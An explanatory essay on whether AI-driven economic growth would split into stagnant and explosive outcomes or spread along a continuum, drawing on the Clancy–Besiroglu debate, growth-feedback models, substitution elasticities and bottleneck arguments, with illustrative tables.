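# Would AI-driven growth come in two distinct outcomes or along a continuum, and how should the competing considerations be averaged?

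## What is being forecast

Economic growth is the yearly increase in an economy's output, adjusted for inflation. For the world as a whole, the usual measure is gross world product (GWP), the total output of all countries in a year, which has recently grown by roughly 3% a year. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how fast GWP would grow if AI systems could do most of the work that people now do. Some expect the growth rate to stay near its historical level or rise by one or two percentage points. Others expect it to rise about tenfold, which they call explosive growth. There is a separate dispute about how likely the rates in between are.

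Writers often describe AI's possible effects on growth as a set of scenarios. The Stanford economist Charles Jones sets out several in a recent paper. In McDowell's (2026) summary, they range from business as usual, in which AI is one more general-purpose technology that keeps growth steady, to endless abundance. A list of scenarios doesn't specify how likely each one is, or how likely the growth rates between them are. To assign those probabilities, a forecaster has to choose the shape of a probability distribution over growth rates.

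### Growth rates as doubling times

Because growth compounds, growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, or about 35 years at 2% and under three years at 30%.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after ten years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
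| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

Ten years of 20% annual growth add up to about as much as ninety years at 2%. The economist Matt Clancy made this comparison in a written debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2023. He pointed out that ninety years was enough time to go from covered wagons to rocket ships.

### Two definitions of explosive growth

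The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?* used a demanding definition, under which growth had to reach at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century and stay there for at least a decade. Clancy took the past rate to be 2% a year in output per person, which makes the threshold 20% a year.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) of the research institute Epoch AI use another definition. They count growth as explosive if GWP in some year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing GWP with its earlier peak excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut GWP from 100 to 70 and it then rebounded to 98, growth in the rebound year would be 40%, but it would not count as explosive because the world would be no richer than before the disaster. GWP here means measured output, as competent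 statistical agencies would report it.

The 20% and 30% thresholds describe much the same kind of acceleration. The first is ten times 2% growth in output per person, and the second is ten times 3% growth in world output, which is faster because population grows too. The definitions differ more in how long the growth must last. Three years of world growth at 35% would meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition but not the debate's, which requires a decade. With a stable population, fifteen years of steady 22% growth per person would meet the debate's definition without ever reaching Erdil and Besiroglu's 130% mark. From here on, "explosive growth" means growth about ten times today's rate, usually set at 30% a year or more in GWP, unless the decade-long definition is named.

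Single countries have got part of the way to explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year while catching up with richer economies, and once reached around 15%. In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Clancy accepted that 10% has some precedent, but called a continuous 20% "very ambitious". He said the countries that do reach 20% are nearly always small ones that have just discovered natural resources. Growth between 5% and 20% is therefore not very unusual for a country, but it would be quite new for the world as a whole, and most of that range would not count as explosive growth under either definition.

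### Distributions, peaks and mixtures

A probability distribution over growth rates divides 100% of a forecaster's belief among all the rates that might occur. If the distribution is drawn as a curve with growth rates on the horizontal axis, the area under the curve across any range is the probability that growth falls in that range. A peak is a rate where the curve is higher than on either side. A bimodal distribution has two peaks with less likely rates between them.

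A forecast can have two peaks because the forecaster thinks the world is in one of two states but does not know which. The forecaster draws a distribution for each state, weights each by the probability of that state, and adds them to get a mixture. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a world where growth centres on 3%, and a 40% chance of one where it centres on 30%. The average of that mixture is 13.8%, which may be unlikely in both worlds, so a forecaster who reported only the average could be giving a rate they did not expect.

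A mixture need not be bimodal, though. If growth in the faster world could be anywhere from 5% to 60%, its curve is low and wide and fills in the dip between the two peaks. In the simplest case, where two bell curves have equal weight and width, the mixture has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart (the standard deviation is the usual measure of a curve's spread). Someone can therefore firmly believe in two distinct states of the world and still have a forecast with a single peak.

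The main reason to expect a separate fast state is a feedback argument that relies on increasing returns to scale, where doubling all inputs more than doubles output. If money can buy more AI labour, higher output could fund more of it, which would raise output further and speed up growth. The counterargument is a list of possible blockers, considerations that would each prevent explosive growth on their own if they held strongly enough. Tight regulation of AI is an obvious candidate.

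### With and without the "if"

Most of the published numbers are conditional. They give the chance of explosive growth *if* AI arrives that can do most or all human work. In the *Asterisk* debate the condition covered running companies, designing and carrying out scientific experiments and directing films, so it went far beyond the language models of the time. An unconditional forecast also has to allow for the chance that no such AI appears:

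P(explosive growth) = P(AI) × P(explosive growth, given AI) + P(no AI) × P(explosive growth, given no AI)

Besiroglu put the first term at about 80% for this century and, in the debate, the conditional probability at 65%. If explosive growth without such AI has a negligible chance, multiplying the two gives an overall probability of explosive growth of about 52%.

This distinction is easy to lose, even in careful work. In their introduction, Erdil and Besiroglu give an unconditional estimate, calling the odds of widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth by the end of the century "about even". In their discussion section, they rate explosive growth "about as likely as not" given AI that can replace human workers, which on their scale means 33% to 66%. Both estimates can be right, but only if the conditional probability is toward the top of that range. If such AI has an 80% chance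 of being developed, for example, even odds overall require a conditional probability of about 62%.

Whether the forecast is conditional on such AI also affects its shape. An unconditional forecast mixes worlds with such AI and worlds without it, and growth in the worlds without it clusters near today's rate. Someone who thinks AI would bring growth of about 15%, give or take a little, therefore has a conditional forecast with one peak and an unconditional forecast with two. People can argue for a long time about whether the distribution has two peaks if they have not agreed which forecast they mean.

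### Level effects, growth effects and substitution

A growth effect changes an economy's growth rate permanently, or at least for a long time. A level effect is a one-time rise in output, which raises the growth rate only while it is happening. Besiroglu gave an example in the Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. If the world's population suddenly doubled, and population and technology then kept growing at their old rates, total output would jump and then grow from that higher level no faster than before.

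A level effect that raised GWP by half in a single year would meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, but it would fail the ten-year test unless the rise was large enough to last the decade. Whether a level effect counts as explosive also depends on how long the rise takes. Erdil and Besiroglu note that even a 10,000-fold increase in GWP would not be explosive if it were spread evenly over 80 years, since growth would then be about 12% a year, which is in the middle ground.

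The size of AI's level effect depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or good can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which buyers use two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Butter and margarine do nearly the same job in a cake, so a small difference in price is enough to make a baker switch, and the elasticity is high. Flour can't do the job of eggs, so the elasticity between them is low. If flour became free, the baker could still bake only as many cakes as the eggs allowed, and would soon be spending almost the whole budget on eggs. Eggs would be the bottleneck, meaning the input that stays scarce and limits total output while the others become abundant.

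Erdil and Besiroglu take 0.45 to 0.87 as a plausible range for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States, based on a statistical review of earlier estimates. Any value below 1 means that scarce tasks hold the rest back. They then model a simplified economy with an elasticity of 0.5, in which AI provides a practically unlimited supply of nine tenths of all tasks and humans do the last tenth. Output rises a hundredfold. A factor of ten comes from workers all moving to the remaining tenth of tasks, and another factor of ten comes from the abundance of everything else, which partly makes up for what is still scarce.

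A hundredfold rise means growth of slightly more than 30% a year if it takes 17 years, and just under 10% if it takes 50. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that unlimited supply is a generous approximation, that nobody has good information on the share of tasks that would stay with humans, and that the whole rise might take too long for growth to be explosive at any point.

### The forecasts of 2023, and since

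Clancy, then a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance in the debate, "depending on how I'm feeling", with most of that probability near the low end of the explosive range. He expected AI to speed up growth but doubted the effect would be that large, because he foresaw many small bottlenecks, each slowing the spread of AI a little. In *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, a note to his newsletter's readers, he called somewhat faster growth "pretty likely" and growth of 20% and up "pretty unlikely".

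Besiroglu, then at MIT and Epoch AI, said 65%. By the end of the exchange, he said that any estimate from 25% to 75% struck a balance between the conflicting evidence. The top of Clancy's range is 20%, close to the bottom of Besiroglu's. It is also the threshold below which Erdil and Besiroglu, in their review, call a conditional probability unreasonably low.

When 80,000 Hours later asked Clancy whether enormous effort aimed at the bottlenecks would change his mind, he said he was unsure and repeated his estimate of 10% to 20%, calling it a "weird middle ground" between enthusiasts and sceptics. Besiroglu has raised his estimate. On Hear This Idea he put the conditional probability at "maybe three-fourths", then said his unconditional probability was roughly the same, close to 80%. These figures can't both be literally right, because the unconditional probability could exceed the conditional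 one only if explosive growth were more likely without the AI than with it. He probably meant that he is nearly sure the AI will come.

The episode description for Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025) goes further and calls both Erdil and Besiroglu "convinced" of explosive growth, with the economy doubling every year or two, which is growth of 41% to 100% a year. The wording is the host's and doesn't give a probability. The same description says the two men expect advanced AI only after 2045, so their confidence in explosive growth doesn't mean they expect it soon.

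### The same probability, a different shape

Suppose two forecasters both give a 30% chance to growth of 30% a year or more. The figures below are invented.

| World growth per year | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 60% | 20% |
| 5% to 15% | 5% | 28% |
| 15% to 30% | 5% | 22% |
| 30% or more | 30% | 30% |

A and B give the same answer to the headline question, but they disagree about how likely growth between 5% and 30% is. A thinks AI will either speed up growth dramatically or have little effect, and gives this middle range a 10% chance. B gives it 50%. A government that planned only for the two extremes would be roughly following A's forecast, but it would ignore outcomes that B considers 50% likely.

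Pooling (combining the probabilities of several forecasters or models into one) does not recover the lost information. Averaging the midpoint of Clancy's range with Besiroglu's 65% gives 40%, which is as compatible with A's kind of curve as with B's.

The interviewer on Hear This Idea asked Besiroglu how "all or nothing" his uncertainty felt. Besiroglu called it "some smooth thing". He said that a dozen or so considerations push growth up or down, and that it makes sense to average over them while allowing for the way they move together. For instance, if AI turns out to be weak, it will also be easier to regulate and to keep out of jobs that people prefer other people to do. An unknown such as AI's strength, which makes several considerations stronger or weaker at once, is a common cause. His resulting forecast had a large mass of probability at about 3% growth a year, with the rest spread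 over a long range of high rates. It is unclear from his description whether this is one continuous spread or one sharp peak with a second, very broad one beside it.

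## The case for two separate outcomes

The idea that growth will either stay ordinary or become explosive, with little in between, comes more from economic models than from forecasters' own statements. In the Hear This Idea interview, the interviewer suggested that "either we get into this feedback loop regime, or AI things stutter out", but Besiroglu preferred a smoother picture. The forecast of two separate outcomes is therefore an inference, based mainly on a threshold in growth theory with opposite long-run results on either side.

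### The feedback threshold

Erdil and Besiroglu start from a simple equation for output:

Y = A × K^β

K is the stock of capital, which here includes machines, buildings and the computers that run AI workers. A is the level of technology. The exponent β describes how output responds to capital, so that when K rises by 1%, output rises by about β%. The argument for a β near 1 is that a firm can build a second copy of a factory, staff it in the same way and make twice as much. With human staff, this soon fails for the economy as a whole because spending more can't quickly produce more people, but it can buy more AI workers.

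A second equation describes research:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

The variable I is research spending. If researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, λ is below 1. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, φ is above zero. In the long run, 1% more research spending makes technology about (λ/φ)% more advanced.

Suppose output rises by 10%, and the economy goes on spending the same shares of it on capital and research. Both then rise by 10% too. With λ/φ at 0.32 and β at 0.9 (an illustrative value), the extra capital adds about 9% to output and the extra research eventually adds about 3.2%. The economy put in 10% and got back 12.2%, so the next turn of the loop starts from a larger increase. If β were 0.6, it would get back only 9.2%, and each turn would add less than the one before. Growth feeds itself if

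λ/φ + β > 1

The figure of 0.32 comes from a 2020 study of American productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. This figure implies that any β above 0.68 is enough.

The same arithmetic shows why growth isn't accelerating today. Besiroglu puts labour's share of world output at 65% to 70%, which leaves 30% to 35% for capital. In the standard model, capital's share of income is also its exponent, β. Adding 0.32 gives 0.62 to 0.67, well short of 1. If AI could do all human work, β would be close to 1 and the total about 1.32.

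Below the threshold, growth slowly fades towards zero unless something outside the loop, usually a growing population, sustains it. Above the threshold, the growth rate keeps rising as output rises, which economists call hyperbolic growth. Erdil and Besiroglu write it as dY/dt ∝ Y^c, where c measures the returns to scale and is greater than 1. Taken literally, the equation implies that output becomes infinite on a definite date. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has studied similar equations for AI systems that improve AI systems, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The equation can still describe much of the rise in output before some limit slows it.

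So over a long enough period, economies on the two sides of the threshold become very different. Steady growth of 10% a year for centuries would require the total to be exactly 1, or a population that grew very fast throughout. An economy might pass through the middle range, but nothing obvious would keep it there.

### The knife-edge objection

Critics of explosive growth object that the feedback models depend on a knife edge, which is economists' term for a condition that has to hold exactly. If a small change in β is enough to turn fading growth into infinite output, they argue, the result comes from the choice of β and not from anything known about AI. They also doubt that λ/φ would stay at 0.32 if AI multiplied the world's research effort many times, since the returns could fall towards zero. And increasing returns in one place need not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy,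 because a city that attracts talented people becomes more productive partly at the expense of the places they leave.

The complaint about sensitivity applies more strongly to steady growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) points out that theorists have spent decades looking for a model in which growth is reliably exponential. In most of their models, growth stays exponential only if some parameter takes an exact value, and any departure from it sends growth towards infinity or zero. The economist Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of models shares this problem. Explosive growth requires only that an inequality hold, and any β from just above 0.68 upwards would satisfy it.

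This answers the concern about fragility well, but it doesn't resolve the doubts about 0.32. Besiroglu himself said on Hear This Idea that the data behind such estimates are poor. The series are short and move together, so he reckoned they amounted to "effectively three data points". If the true value were 0.1, β would have to exceed 0.9. Besiroglu describes the measured returns to capital and labour as "roughly constant returns or maybe slightly worse", so the economy might fall on either side of that threshold.

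Some pressure in the economy may also keep growth on the knife edge. In economist Pietro Peretto's 2020 model, research has increasing returns, which would normally make growth accelerate. But the profits attract new firms, which spread research spending more thinly, by just enough to keep growth constant. Davidson found some of the model's implications hard to believe. It requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, although many markets have become concentrated in a few firms, and it implies that a law against new firms would send output to infinity. Even so, the model slightly raised his expectation that long-run growth would be exponential. If anything like Peretto's mechanism is at work, growth after AI could settle at a steady rate, possibly in the middle range, and the threshold would no longer separate two distinct outcomes.

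### Stagnation and explosion from the same theory

Davidson used this theory to explain why growth sped up for thousands of years and then stopped speeding up. In the historical estimates he cites, world growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. For most of that time, higher output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output further. This feedback loop ended around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown at about 2% a year.

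Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to the long record of world output, and if the curve continued, output would become infinite by 2047. Davidson didn't accept this as a forecast, because it assumes that higher output still leads to more people. AI could restore a similar link, because higher output could pay for more computers to run AI workers. In that case he would expect growth to accelerate as it did before 1880.

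Without such AI, the theory points towards stagnation. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, yet growth in output per person has only held steady, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. As population growth slows during this century, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, and growth in output per person will fall. Davidson assigned about 75% probability to this kind of explanation for recent growth. He concluded that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible.

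If a forecaster fully accepted the theory, their unconditional forecast would have one peak below today's growth rate and another far above it. Davidson did not go that far. He thought the possibilities for long-run growth were "wide open", which suggests a broad range more than two distinct outcomes. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. The other 70% covers everything slower, including growth of 10% or 20%.

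Another reading of history would support a gap more directly. Davidson notes that most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a structural change around the industrial revolution, which suggests a single step up from one growth rate to another. If growth moves in steps, AI will either bring another step or leave growth near its current rate.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether growth sped up in a step or through feedback between people and ideas. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE, as we would expect from feedback. But Roodman's feedback model does not easily explain the speed of growth around the industrial revolution, which is some evidence for a step. Even a step can be slow, though. World growth seems to have risen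 throughout the period from 1500 to 1900, so the world may have spent centuries at rates between the old one and the new.

### Feedback that starts in software

The loop could start in one industry before it reaches the whole economy. Software is an obvious candidate because AI can write and test much of it without waiting for new laboratories. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version, in which better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Past growth rates indicate which side of the threshold this loop is on. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it, the loop will accelerate once AI does all the research. As the title suggests, limits on how much research can usefully be done in parallel could delay this.

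Besiroglu and colleagues tried to measure the returns using Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test each proposed change by playing the new version against the old one in a long series of games, and they adopt the change if the new version wins often enough. The researchers measured effort by the number of tests and progress by the computing power that successful changes saved. They found that doubling the growth of effort slightly less than doubled the growth of efficiency, so better software alone would fall just short of the threshold. Besiroglu added that a growing economy would also supply more computers, which could make up the difference.

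*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, 2026) extends the threshold to many sectors. In the model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

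Links between sectors can make growth accelerate when it would otherwise fade. Suppose that a 10% improvement in either of two sectors leads to a further 7% improvement in the same sector. Without links, growth in each sector would fade. But if a 10% improvement in either sector also adds 4% to the other, then improving both by 10% leads to a further 11% improvement in each, and growth accelerates.

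The working paper includes a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and automation elsewhere reaches only 5%, the simulation produces a singularity (a quantity growing to infinity in finite time) within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

This model supports a gap better than any other here, because six years is too short for growth to stay long at middling rates. The 5% is also a low requirement for the rest of the economy, but full automation of software research is a much higher one. The calibration also extends trends from a period when people did most of the research to one when they would do none of it. The simulation shows how abrupt the change could be if AI fully automated software research, but a forecaster still has to judge how likely that is, and how growth would look if AI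 did most of the research but not all of it.

### Gains that come late

If some tasks are bottlenecks, growth could also stay low for a long time and then rise steeply without any feedback through research. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplified economy, output is 1/(1 − *f*)² times its original level after AI has taken over a fraction *f* of tasks. Each further task therefore raises output by more than the last. Output rises a hundredfold once AI does nine tenths of all tasks, and most of that gain comes near the end.

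The figures below are illustrative. They assume that AI takes over one more percentage point of all tasks each year and leave out every other source of growth.

| Share of tasks done by AI | Output, as a multiple of the start | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2% |
| 50% | 4 | 4% |
| 80% | 25 | 11% |
| 90% | 100 | 23% |
| 95% | 400 | 56% |

Automating the first half of the tasks multiplies output by 4, and automating the next 40% multiplies it by 25. For fifty years automation adds only 2% to 4% a year to output, so an economist looking at the statistics could reasonably conclude that AI is an ordinary technology.

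The shape of the forecast then depends on where automation is likely to stop. If it stalls at half of all tasks, the total gain is a factor of four, or less than 3% a year over half a century. If it continues past 95%, growth becomes explosive. Besiroglu asked on Hear This Idea why it would stop at 80% or 90%, given the large incentive to automate the rest. Work that only people can do would become extremely expensive relative to everything else, so the reward for automating it would keep growing. If he is right, automation would tend either to stall early or to run almost to completion, and growth outcomes would cluster at the two ends. His argument is weaker where laws or preferences protect the last tasks, since higher prices may not change those laws or preferences.

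Even if AI eventually automates every task, growth might not rise suddenly. If the share of tasks automated increases by one percentage point a year, growth takes about 33 years to rise from 5% to 30%. Growth would skip most of the middle range only if AI took over the last tasks within a few years of one another.

Besiroglu expects automation to be faster than in the table. He cites estimates that starting to automate tasks on a large scale takes not much less computing power than finishing, and he thinks the process would probably take less than about three decades. He estimates that automating 80% to 90% of tasks could raise output between a hundredfold and a thousandfold. Over two or three decades, that would mean average growth of 17% to 41% a year, the low end of which is well below the usual threshold for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite work by the economist Philippe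 Aghion and colleagues in which bottlenecks limit growth even when automation is nearly complete.

### How quickly the two sides separate

The feedback threshold concerns the very long run, but most forecasts of explosive growth are about this century. To see how far apart the two sides of the threshold would be after a few decades, suppose that dY/dt = aY^c and that growth starts at 3% a year. The growth rate is then proportional to Y^(c−1). If c is above 1, output becomes infinite after 1/((c − 1) × 0.03) years.

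The calculations below are again illustrative and treat growth as continuous. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, c is 1.32 when β is 1.

| c | Growth after output has risen tenfold | Growth after output has risen a hundredfold | Growth in year 50 | Years until output diverges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 2.6% | never |
| 1.1 | 3.8% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 333 |
| 1.32 | 6.3% | 13% | 5.8% | 104 |
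| 1.5 | 9.5% | 30% | 12% | 67 |

After 50 years, the economies just below and just above the threshold are growing at 2.6% and 3.5%, and a statistician could easily mistake the difference for normal variation between decades. After 300 years, the first is growing at 1.6% and the second at 30%. The threshold matters in the long run, but growth at year 50 rises with c without a jump at c = 1. A forecaster who thought c could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5 would therefore have one continuous spread of growth rates for year 50, even if they were certain that growth would eventually either stagnate or explode.

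The economies that do explode also spend a long time in the middle range. Under this equation, the climb from 5% to 30% growth takes half the total time before output diverges. That is 33 years if c is 1.5 and 52 years if c is 1.32.

The equation also assumes that feedback is instantaneous, but in practice each turn of the loop takes time. Ord shows that this matters, though he writes about AI capability rather than GWP. Suppose each generation of AI systems builds the next, and a generation never takes less than some minimum time. Capability can then grow faster than any exponential, but it can't reach infinity by a fixed date, because that would require the time per generation to shrink rapidly towards zero. So there is a class of paths between exponential growth and a singularity. But these paths still accelerate without limit, so they are no more reason than the hyperbolic path to expect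 an economy to settle at 10% or 20% growth.

The slow climb in the table depends partly on the starting rate of 3%, and cheap AI workers could make growth start much higher. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a model in which growth comes only from investing output in more machines and AI workers, without increasing returns or technological progress. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, using hardware prices and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. To reach that rate, the economy would have to save about 20% of its output, which Western countries have done in the past. They find that delays of a few years in investment reduce growth only slightly.

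This makes explosive growth more plausible, but the model has no threshold separating it from slower growth. With saving at 20%, rearranging their formula and ignoring depreciation gives growth of 30% a year if an AI worker costs $15,000, about 18.5% at $30,000 and 8% at $100,000. Besiroglu has said that even $100,000 might be cheap enough for explosive growth if the economy invested enough of its income, but by the formula it would have to invest about 75%.

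Increasing returns would then speed up growth, whatever its starting rate. With c at 1.32, an economy that started out growing at 18.5% would reach 30% growth in six or seven years, and one that started at 8% would take almost 29 years.

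## The case for a continuum of growth rates

In the last calculation, growth takes almost 29 years to climb from 8% to 30%, even though the economy can use every AI worker it pays for. If obstacles slow the spread of AI, growth could stay at middling rates for much longer. The case for a continuum is that growth rates of about 4% to 20% a year deserve substantial probability, because how fast AI spreads and how much work it takes over are both matters of degree.

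### Many small bottlenecks

Clancy made a version of this argument in his debate with Besiroglu. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks", none of which could prevent explosive growth alone, and different ones would matter in different industries. A manufacturer might run short of a rare raw material. Crops take a season to grow, and a drug trial has to wait for the disease to run its course. Some jobs leave few records that a machine could learn from, so an AI system with a robot body might have to learn them as slowly as a human apprentice does. Licensing rules would slow some industries, as would customers who prefer a human teacher or performer.

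Some work adds little to total output however well AI does it. If two rival firms both use AI to improve their advertising, each may cancel out the other's gains. Clancy expected similar arms races in politics and in disputes over patents.

He accepted that a few industries would have no serious bottlenecks and might see explosive progress. But their products will become cheap and make up little of GDP unless people want far more of them. For example, if AI cuts the price of an industry's product by 90% and customers buy twice as much, spending on it falls by 80%. An industry that was 10% of the economy would then shrink to about 2%. Even if its output then grew by 50% a year, it would add only about one percentage point to GDP growth.

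Besiroglu responded to the bottlenecks one at a time. A rocket company could launch a hundred designs at once, instead of launching one, watching it explode and starting again. Simulations could replace some experiments. A raw material could hold back the economy only if it was vital, had no substitute even with much better technology, and was so scarce that enormous effort could not increase the supply about tenfold. He had seen no evidence that any particular material met all these conditions.

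Clancy found most of these answers speculative. Any one of them might be right, but explosive growth requires a great many of them to be right together, and he suspected that most combinations would not produce it. This is a good reason to lower the probability of explosive growth. Where the rest of the probability should go depends on how partial automation affects the growth rate.

### Automating half the tasks of innovation

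Clancy used a simplified version of a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, inventing enough new technology for 2% annual growth takes an enormous number of tasks, from developing theories to working out how to manufacture the result. Inventors can't skip any of them. Innovation also gets harder over time, so each task needs 1% more hours every year to keep progress at the same pace.

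Now suppose machines take over half the tasks and finish them instantly. If the people who used to do those tasks stop working, progress is no faster, because the other half still takes as long as before. If they retrain and join the remaining tasks, each of those has twice as many workers and takes half the time. Progress is then twice as fast, and growth rises from 2% to 4%. By the same arithmetic, automating four fifths of the tasks would raise growth to 10%, and automating nine tenths would raise it to 20%. These gains would fade as innovation got harder, unless automation continued.

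Steady automation can keep growth constant. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the freed workers make up for the 1% increase in difficulty, and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thinks this roughly describes the 20th century, when machines took over a lot of work but growth did not accelerate.

The table below extends his example to faster automation. For illustration, it assumes that difficulty rises half as fast as technology advances, which matches his figures of 1% and 2%. Growth then moves towards twice the rate of automation.

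| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Growth after 20 years | Growth after 40 years | Rate that growth approaches | Tasks left to people after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 67% |
| 2% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4% | 45% |
| 5% | 4% | 6.5% | 10% | 14% |
| 10% | 9% | 17% | 20% | 2% |
| 15% | 18% | 29% | 30% | 0.2% |

So steady automation could hold growth in the middle range. Any steady rate of automation between 2% and 10% a year moves growth towards a rate between 4% and 20%. A forecaster who is unsure about the rate of automation should therefore spread probability smoothly across growth rates too.

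This pattern depends on automation proceeding steadily. Clancy named two ways it could end. Automation could speed up, or machines could take over every task in innovation, which would start the feedback between output and research. Aghion and his co-authors also recognised the second possibility. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI's effect on research, summarises their result as showing that a singularity is possible in principle, but that growth is in fact limited by the sectors that are hardest to improve.

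### Why small brakes tend to produce one peak

Clancy's bottlenecks slow the rate at which AI takes over tasks. In the table, long-run growth is proportional to that rate, so a bottleneck that slows automation by a fifth also cuts long-run growth by a fifth. A second bottleneck of the same size cuts the remaining growth by a fifth.

Suppose growth would be 40% without any bottlenecks, and there are ten possible bottlenecks. Each independently has a 50% chance of cutting growth by a fifth and otherwise has no effect. These numbers are invented, but the resulting distribution of growth rates has a typical shape.

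| Growth per year | Probability |
|---|---|
| 4% to 10% | 17% |
| 10% to 20% | 66% |
| 20% to 30% | 16% |
| 30% or more | 1% |

The median growth rate is 13%, and the possible rates range from about 4% to 40%. The distribution has one peak and a longer tail on the right. Explosive growth requires at least nine of the ten bottlenecks to have no effect, so its probability is low even though each bottleneck has a 50% chance of having no effect.

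The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve if none of them is much larger than the rest. The logarithm of growth therefore roughly follows a bell curve, and growth itself has a roughly lognormal distribution, with a single peak and a long right tail.

This argument supports one peak but doesn't establish where it is. If each bottleneck cut growth by only 5%, there would still be one peak, but the chance of growth above 30% would be 62%. Clancy's low estimate of the chance of explosive growth therefore depends on the size of the bottlenecks as well as their number.

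The continuum also depends on no single bottleneck being a blocker. Adding an eleventh bottleneck with a 50% chance of cutting growth by 90% would split the distribution into two groups, one centred on 13% and the other on 1.3%. If a single fact decided whether all ten original bottlenecks held or none did, growth would be either 40% or about 4%.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, who developed the innovation model with two co-authors, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth can accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back the others. This delays the large gains. As a precedent, Jones points out that desktop computers give us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still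 have to decide which matrix to invert.

A longer paper turns the idea into a model with numbers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine the outputs of all tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1, the exponent inside the bracket is negative, so a task with infinite output contributes zero to the sum. If every task but one has infinite output, total output equals the output of the remaining task.

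They set σ at 0.3, lower than most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, because those estimates also include firms handing tasks from people to machines. Substitution must be harder when the division of tasks is held fixed, so they treat the estimates as an upper limit on σ.

The choice of elasticity makes a large difference. In the simplified economy described earlier, unlimited AI labour on nine tenths of all tasks raises output a hundredfold if the elasticity is 0.5, but only about 27-fold if it is 0.3. Spread over 30 years, these gains amount to growth of about 17% and 12% a year, both in the middle range.

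Computers provide some evidence that σ is low. Their share of income in American business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0% even as computing power multiplied. Jones and Tonetti point out that we should expect this if σ is below 1. Clancy expects the same of any industry whose products get cheaper faster than people find new uses for them.

#### What the model implies for growth

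Jones and Tonetti first estimate how much automation has contributed to past growth. They find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks from people to machines. If American businesses had kept the 1950 division of tasks, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. One important input is shaky, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks had been automated in each year, a measurement they themselves call "heroic".

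They then simulate a future in which new ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and automation in research produces more ideas. If AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector since 1950, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, where productivity grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, incomes become infinite around 2060.

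These two outcomes come from different settings of the same model, which also allows the settings between them. Productivity in agriculture, for instance, grew by 3.3% a year, faster than in business as a whole and much more slowly than in computing. If productivity across an economy's tasks grew at an intermediate speed, the economy would reach any given growth rate at an intermediate date.

Even in the fast case, growth spends years in the middle range. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor's blog post on the paper, growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. If it then followed a hyperbolic path to infinity in 2060, it would not pass 30% until about 2051. The blogger thinks this is too slow and expects at least 30% by 2040, because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to assume.

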